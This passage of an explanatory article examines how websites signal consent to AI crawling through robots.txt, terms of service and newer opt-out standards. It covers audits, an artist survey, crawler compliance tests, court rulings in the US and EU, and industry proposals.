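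The cross-table also conflicts with other figures in the audit. Its row of full blocks adds up to 20.9%, but the audit elsewhere reports 25.9% for OpenAI alone and at least 28% for all tracked organisations. The paper doesn't explain the gap of about 7 points. Even if all 7 were wrongly counted in the cell for open robots.txt files and terms that ban crawling, removing them would leave 28% of the text in that cell, so the mismatch between robots.txt files and terms of service would remain.

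One might expect owners who block crawlers in robots.txt to ban crawling in their terms more often than other owners do. The table shows no such link. Terms ban crawling for 54% of the fully blocked text and 61% of the rest. A few very large sites could distort shares of tokens, but a later count of sites points the same way. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, examined 1,895 of the most visited websites, almost all in English:

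| | robots.txt bans scraping | robots.txt does not |
|---|---|---|
| Terms ban scraping | 501 | 1,024 |
| Terms do not | 101 | 269 |

More than half of the sites ban scraping (automated copying) only in their terms. Terms ban scraping on 83% of the sites where robots.txt also bans it and on 79% of the sites where it doesn't. Imperial and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the documents and checked 15% of the sites by hand, with 97.9% agreement on terms and 98.9% on robots.txt. They left out sites with conditional restrictions, so the table doesn't show how often a conditional policy matches the site's robots.txt.

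### Naming crawlers and naming uses

Few site owners are likely to want their terms applied literally. Terms that ban crawling cover 59.7% of the tokens from the largest C4 sites, but sites that fully block Google's search crawler supply only 1.0%. Nearly all the sites with such a ban therefore leave at least some pages open to Google Search, which brings them readers. There is only weak evidence for reading a general ban as an objection to crawlers as such, or an open robots.txt as acceptance of AI training.

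Robots.txt and terms of service diverge largely because robots.txt names crawlers, while terms of service can set conditions on what people do with the content afterwards. Ben Popper, host of The Stack Overflow Podcast, said in the episode *Tragedy of the (data) commons* that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had shared its data for education, academic research and personal use but not for commercial use. Robots.txt can't express this distinction, because a rule for CCBot affects companies and academics alike. Terms that allow only non-commercial use cover about 9% of the tokens in the audit's cross-table, and for most of that text robots.txt contains a full or partial block. Longpre and colleagues suspect that some of these blocks keep out researchers the owners didn't mean to exclude.

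iFixit, which publishes free repair guides, had the opposite problem. Its terms explicitly prohibited using its content to train an AI model without written permission, but its robots.txt did not block ClaudeBot. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit's Website a Million Times in a Day*, the crawler made nearly a million requests in one day in July 2024. Anthropic responded with a page that told owners to opt out through robots.txt, and iFixit added the block that week. Its wishes had been in writing all along, in a document that Anthropic's crawler didn't consult.

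AI companies have narrowed the gap somewhat by giving different crawlers different jobs. Longpre said on the podcast that developers were separating training from retrieval, where a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question, partly because some creators might refuse training but still want the readers and credit that retrieval can bring. Anthropic now has ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for pages that a user's question requires, and since October 2026 it has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal. Separate crawlers let an owner choose between uses, but only the uses that each company has separated, and they make the list of crawler names longer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page fetched for a user by a crawler such as ChatGPT-User could end up in the company's training data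 even if the site had blocked its training crawler.

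## Press coverage and the dispute over robots.txt as consent

The New York Times reported on the audit on 19 July 2024 in an article by Kevin Roose, which the Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted as *Data that powers artificial intelligence is disappearing a rapid pace*. Roose wrote that website owners had restricted 5% of the data in the three datasets and 25% of the data from the "highest-quality sources". In the reprint, he quotes only Longpre, who described "a rapid decline in consent to use data across the web" and expected it to affect academics and noncommercial groups as well as AI companies.

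The figures come from the audit, but the headline overstates them. The pages stayed online, anyone could still download the three datasets, and about 95% of the datasets' text came from sites that did not fully block any of the tracked crawlers. "Disappearing" would be a fairer description for a company that obeyed robots.txt and wanted this year's news articles. "Highest-quality" is also imprecise, although Longpre and colleagues use the phrase themselves. They chose these sites for the amount of text they supply and did not rate its quality.

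The Times also had a stake in the dispute. It had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train models, as Roose mentioned. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* lists the Times among the publishers that block several of OpenAI's crawlers.

404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* presented the same numbers as a revolt by website owners. It reported that about 5% of the 14,000 websites had blocked AI scrapers, but the 5% is a share of text, not of websites. "Backlash" also describes only some of the owners. Longpre told 404 Media that some were protecting their livelihoods and others were "looking to commercialize their data in specific ways". For the second group, a block is a way to start negotiations, and several publishers lifted theirs after signing deals with OpenAI.

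### Silence and permission

Longpre also described the change to 404 Media as "consent being revoked", which assumes that site owners had once consented. Longpre and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they make "no assertion" about whether a site without restrictions had consented. They aren't consistent about this, since they forecast a decline in "open and consenting web data sources" in one heading. If the absence of restrictions isn't consent, the audit measured a rise in stated refusals, and the owners of most of the text in the unrestricted 95% have not said whether they consent.

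Silence in robots.txt can arguably be treated as permission, because a website sends its pages to anyone who requests them, the standard lets a crawler fetch whatever the file doesn't forbid, and search engines have worked on that basis since the 1990s. But an owner who didn't block crawlers in 2010 was letting search engines copy pages in exchange for sending readers back, and can't have agreed to a chatbot that answers the reader's question itself. Silence after 2023 is better evidence of consent, provided that the owner knew about AI crawlers and could do something about them.

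### Sites that publish other people's work

A robots.txt file covers a whole host, such as a forum or a blogging service, and only the operator can edit it, so the people who write the posts can't use it to allow or refuse AI training. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites made up mainly of users' contributions supply 28% of the text in C4, 37% in Dolma and 40% in RefinedWeb. The margins of error are wide (12 to 33 percentage points), but even the low estimates for C4 and Dolma are well above 10%.

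Stack Exchange lifted its block on GPTBot after its deal with OpenAI, although its users' answers had not changed. One reply is that contributors let the operator decide when they accept a site's terms to post, which is sometimes right in law. According to the legal appendix of *Who sets the consent signal?*, a Hamburg appeal court in December 2025 treated an image agency's refusal as the photographer's own because the agency held a contractual licence. Still, a contract that lets an operator decide is weak evidence of what the contributors want.

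### What artists know and can change

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* provides the best evidence on whether people know about robots.txt. It surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, recruiting them through artists' professional networks and asking participants to pass the survey on. Two thirds considered themselves professionals, 87% earned money from their art, and just over half lived in North America.

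Of the 203 respondents, 119 (59%) had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers gave them a short explanation, which 113 understood. Three quarters of the group then said they would be likely to use the file, but 77% of the group doubted that AI companies would respect it. One asked why a company undeterred by copyright would heed "a polite notice on a website".

Thirty-eight artists had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, yet 27 of them had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file's contents.

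The 203 artists surveyed are unlikely to be typical. About 120 of them use Glaze, a program that alters images to hinder AI training, and one of the study's researchers helped develop it. Because the sample is so engaged with the issue, it probably overstates how many artists want to block AI and may understate how many have never heard of robots.txt.

The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites from the member directories of two American associations. More than three quarters ran on one of eight hosting services. Only one of the eight, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button that disallowed ten AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had used it. Carbonmade blocked GPTBot and CCBot for every customer, whether or not they wanted this. On most of these sites, then, readers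 can't infer much about an artist's wishes from whether robots.txt blocks AI crawlers.

Many ordinary websites also carry opt-outs that their owners did not write. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Depending on the country, 0.7% to 3.8% of the sites opted out of AI training. Lawenda compared their files with the templates of web platforms to find out who had written the refusal. Default settings from the platform or hosting company produced 15 to 20% of the opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, 71% in Slovakia and 78% in the Czech Republic.

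Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops. Archived copies suggest it added a "no AI training" line to its customers' files in a single update in August or September 2026. About 60% of its shops now carry the line. Where owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a provider's customers do. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

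Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". A default can protect owners who would never have found the setting, and shops can change it. But a count of such files mostly reflects Shoptet's decision. The big newspapers behind much of the 2023 rise have technical staff and lawyers, so their blocks are much more likely to be deliberate.

### Whether crawlers obey

A refusal in robots.txt has little practical value if crawlers ignore it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested whether they comply by setting up two small websites, one that disallowed all crawlers and one that disallowed AI crawlers by name, and logging every request from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read robots.txt and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT,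 visited once without reading the file.

In November 2024 the researchers also asked AI assistants to open the pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read robots.txt and obeyed it. Of the 23 third-party crawlers used by add-on apps in ChatGPT's store, one obeyed the file, one tried to but had a bug, and 21 rarely or never requested it. The test sites held only basic text and images, so crawlers might treat a newspaper's archive differently. The results suggest that in 2024 the large companies' training crawlers generally obeyed robots.txt, and that most violations came from tools that fetch pages for users.

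OpenAI's documentation used to present robots.txt as a control for all three of its main crawlers, including ChatGPT-User. PPC Land reports that the company removed ChatGPT-User from that statement on 9 December 2025. OpenAI now says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its visits. It makes no such exception for GPTBot.

OpenAI reasons that ChatGPT-User acts for a person, who could open the same page in a browser without consulting robots.txt. Publishers can answer that a person with a browser sees the page and its advertisements, while a chatbot's user may see only a summary. AI companies disagree on the issue. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports that Perplexity's equivalent crawler generally ignores the file, while Anthropic says all three of its crawlers respect it.

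The article also cites figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. They show that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed it by name. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and it counts every such visit as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised. Even so, a block on ChatGPT-User clearly means less now than it did when the audit combined that crawler with GPTBot in its figure for OpenAI.

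Site owners who don't trust crawlers can block them at the server. In October 2024, 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawler names this way, and only 2% of those sites also named them in robots.txt. Server blocks can't fully replace robots.txt, because Google-Extended is only a name that Google looks for in that file. Googlebot fetches the pages, so a publisher that blocked it to avoid AI training would risk vanishing from Google's search results.

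### Legal force in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the clearest rulings on AI crawlers and robots.txt went against a publisher. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and CNET, claimed that OpenAI violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by ignoring its robots.txt files. A section of the Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces the passage.

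Ziff Davis had also asked to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). He did not decide whether the allegations were true, but reasoned that they would not make robots.txt an access control, because the file affects only a bot whose maker has chosen to read it.

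The rulings interpret only one section of one statute, and they don't decide whether training on copied articles infringes copyright, a question that doesn't depend on robots.txt. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) describes only a partial victory for OpenAI. Goldman, a law professor, searched a large legal database and found just 17 cases that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion. He considers it unsettled whether ignoring the file could count as trespass on a computer system, and he expects scrapers to cite the lawn comparison in their defence.

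European Union law gives refusals more force. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" that use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means. If the rightholder has not done so, the directive itself permits the copying, so the law does not need to treat silence as the author's consent. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

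European courts have not settled what a valid reservation looks like. Lawenda's appendix describes several decisions that point in different directions:

- In October 2024, in a case about a news-monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.
- That December, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a dispute over a search engine.
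- A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The appeal court called the question disputed.

The Amsterdam ruling matters most for the audit, because many of the files the audit counts as restrictive block only some AI crawlers. If other courts followed Amsterdam, those files would not reserve the owner's rights at all. Whether owners can reserve rights in ordinary language matters for the large share of C4 protected only by terms of service. National laws differ on this: Germany requires a machine-readable reservation for online works, while Slovakia requires no particular form.

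Higher courts may soon settle some of this. The Hamburg case concerns a photographer's claim against LAION, a nonprofit that built a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule in the case on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the text-mining exception covers the training of language models.

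The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show how they meet the AI Act. An early draft required signatories to follow robots.txt. The final code also preserves rights reservations made by other appropriate means. According to the code, signing does not in itself amount to compliance with copyright law. The European Commission's consultation on which opt-out protocols companies should recognise closed in January 2026, but the Commission had published no list by October.

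### Payment, public access and research

Many publishers and artists want to be asked and paid. The surveyed artists' most common reasons for wanting to block crawlers included lack of consent and lack of compensation. *terms.txt*, the proposal for a new web protocol, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". The file can't help with payment because it has no place for a price or a licence and can't verify that a crawler calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot.

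Paying for data would create its own inequality. Longpre told 404 Media that a gap was already opening between companies that can license data and "everyone else who can't". A university group, for example, can't match a licensing deal worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Others defend automated access to public pages as part of an open web. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, points out that journalists and researchers use scraping to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, that the Internet Archive needs it to preserve old pages, and that shoppers benefit when software compares prices. She accepts that AI bots can overload websites and that publishers' economic worries are understandable, but objects to companies writing their business models into internet standards. Her examples are a strong argument against blocking all crawlers, but a weaker one against refusing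 AI training in particular, because most don't involve training a model.

Longpre and colleagues also worry about blunt blocks, such as bans on every crawler or on Common Crawl. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, and many have nothing to do with building chatbots. They predict that small creators will leave the open web or move behind logins. The artists' survey partly supports this, since many respondents had begun sharing less work online or posting it at lower resolution.

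### Signals that name uses

"Consent in Crisis" proposes letting site owners specify how a page may be used, instead of listing which crawlers may fetch it. An owner could then allow only search engines, non-commercial AI, or AI that credits its sources. One short instruction would also cover crawlers that don't exist yet, and an owner could let an archive keep a copy while asking AI companies not to train on it.

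Few websites adopted earlier signals of this kind. The art site DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag for web pages, but in October 2024 only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites used it. The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol, designed for European law, is the main signal in at most 1.7% of the opt-outs that Lawenda found.

In January 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised robots.txt, set up a working group called AI Preferences to define standard terms for how web content may be used and a way to attach them to that content. Like robots.txt, these preferences would be requests that nobody enforces. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that in June the group thought it was nearly finished. In September it asked members for final comments on the drafts but failed to reach consensus.

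Minutes of the IETF AIPREF Working Group later described the group as "back to square one". Members disagreed about basic categories, including the production of foundation models (large models that others build on), AI output and search, but they agreed that search should no longer be a subcategory of AI output. This matters commercially because a publisher that wants search traffic but no AI summaries needs the two to be separate. In March 2026 the group's chairs proposed dropping the contentious terms and finishing a minimal version first.

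The new deadline was August 2026. That month's draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus. The companion draft on attaching preferences to content had expired by July, according to the group's document list, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

Companies have moved faster. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that can allow or refuse three uses: search, AI answers and AI training. The format is close to what the audit recommended, though it has no category for non-commercial research or for attribution. Shoptet's default uses Content Signals, so by October 2026 the format made up 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones.

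Cloudflare also offers to manage its customers' robots.txt files. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), more than 3.8 million domains used that service in September 2025. But the managed file blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, by name. This keeps pages out of Common Crawl's archive, which a signal about how pages may be used could have left open. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 46 of the 47 sites with the managed file were missing from recent Common Crawl lists.

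Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements on new domains, while letting search crawlers through, Search Engine Journal reports. Cloudflare enforces the block on its own network for the bots it recognises, so unlike a robots.txt request, it doesn't depend on their cooperation. Site owners can now distinguish between uses in a way robots.txt never allowed, but Cloudflare makes the choice for them unless they change the setting.
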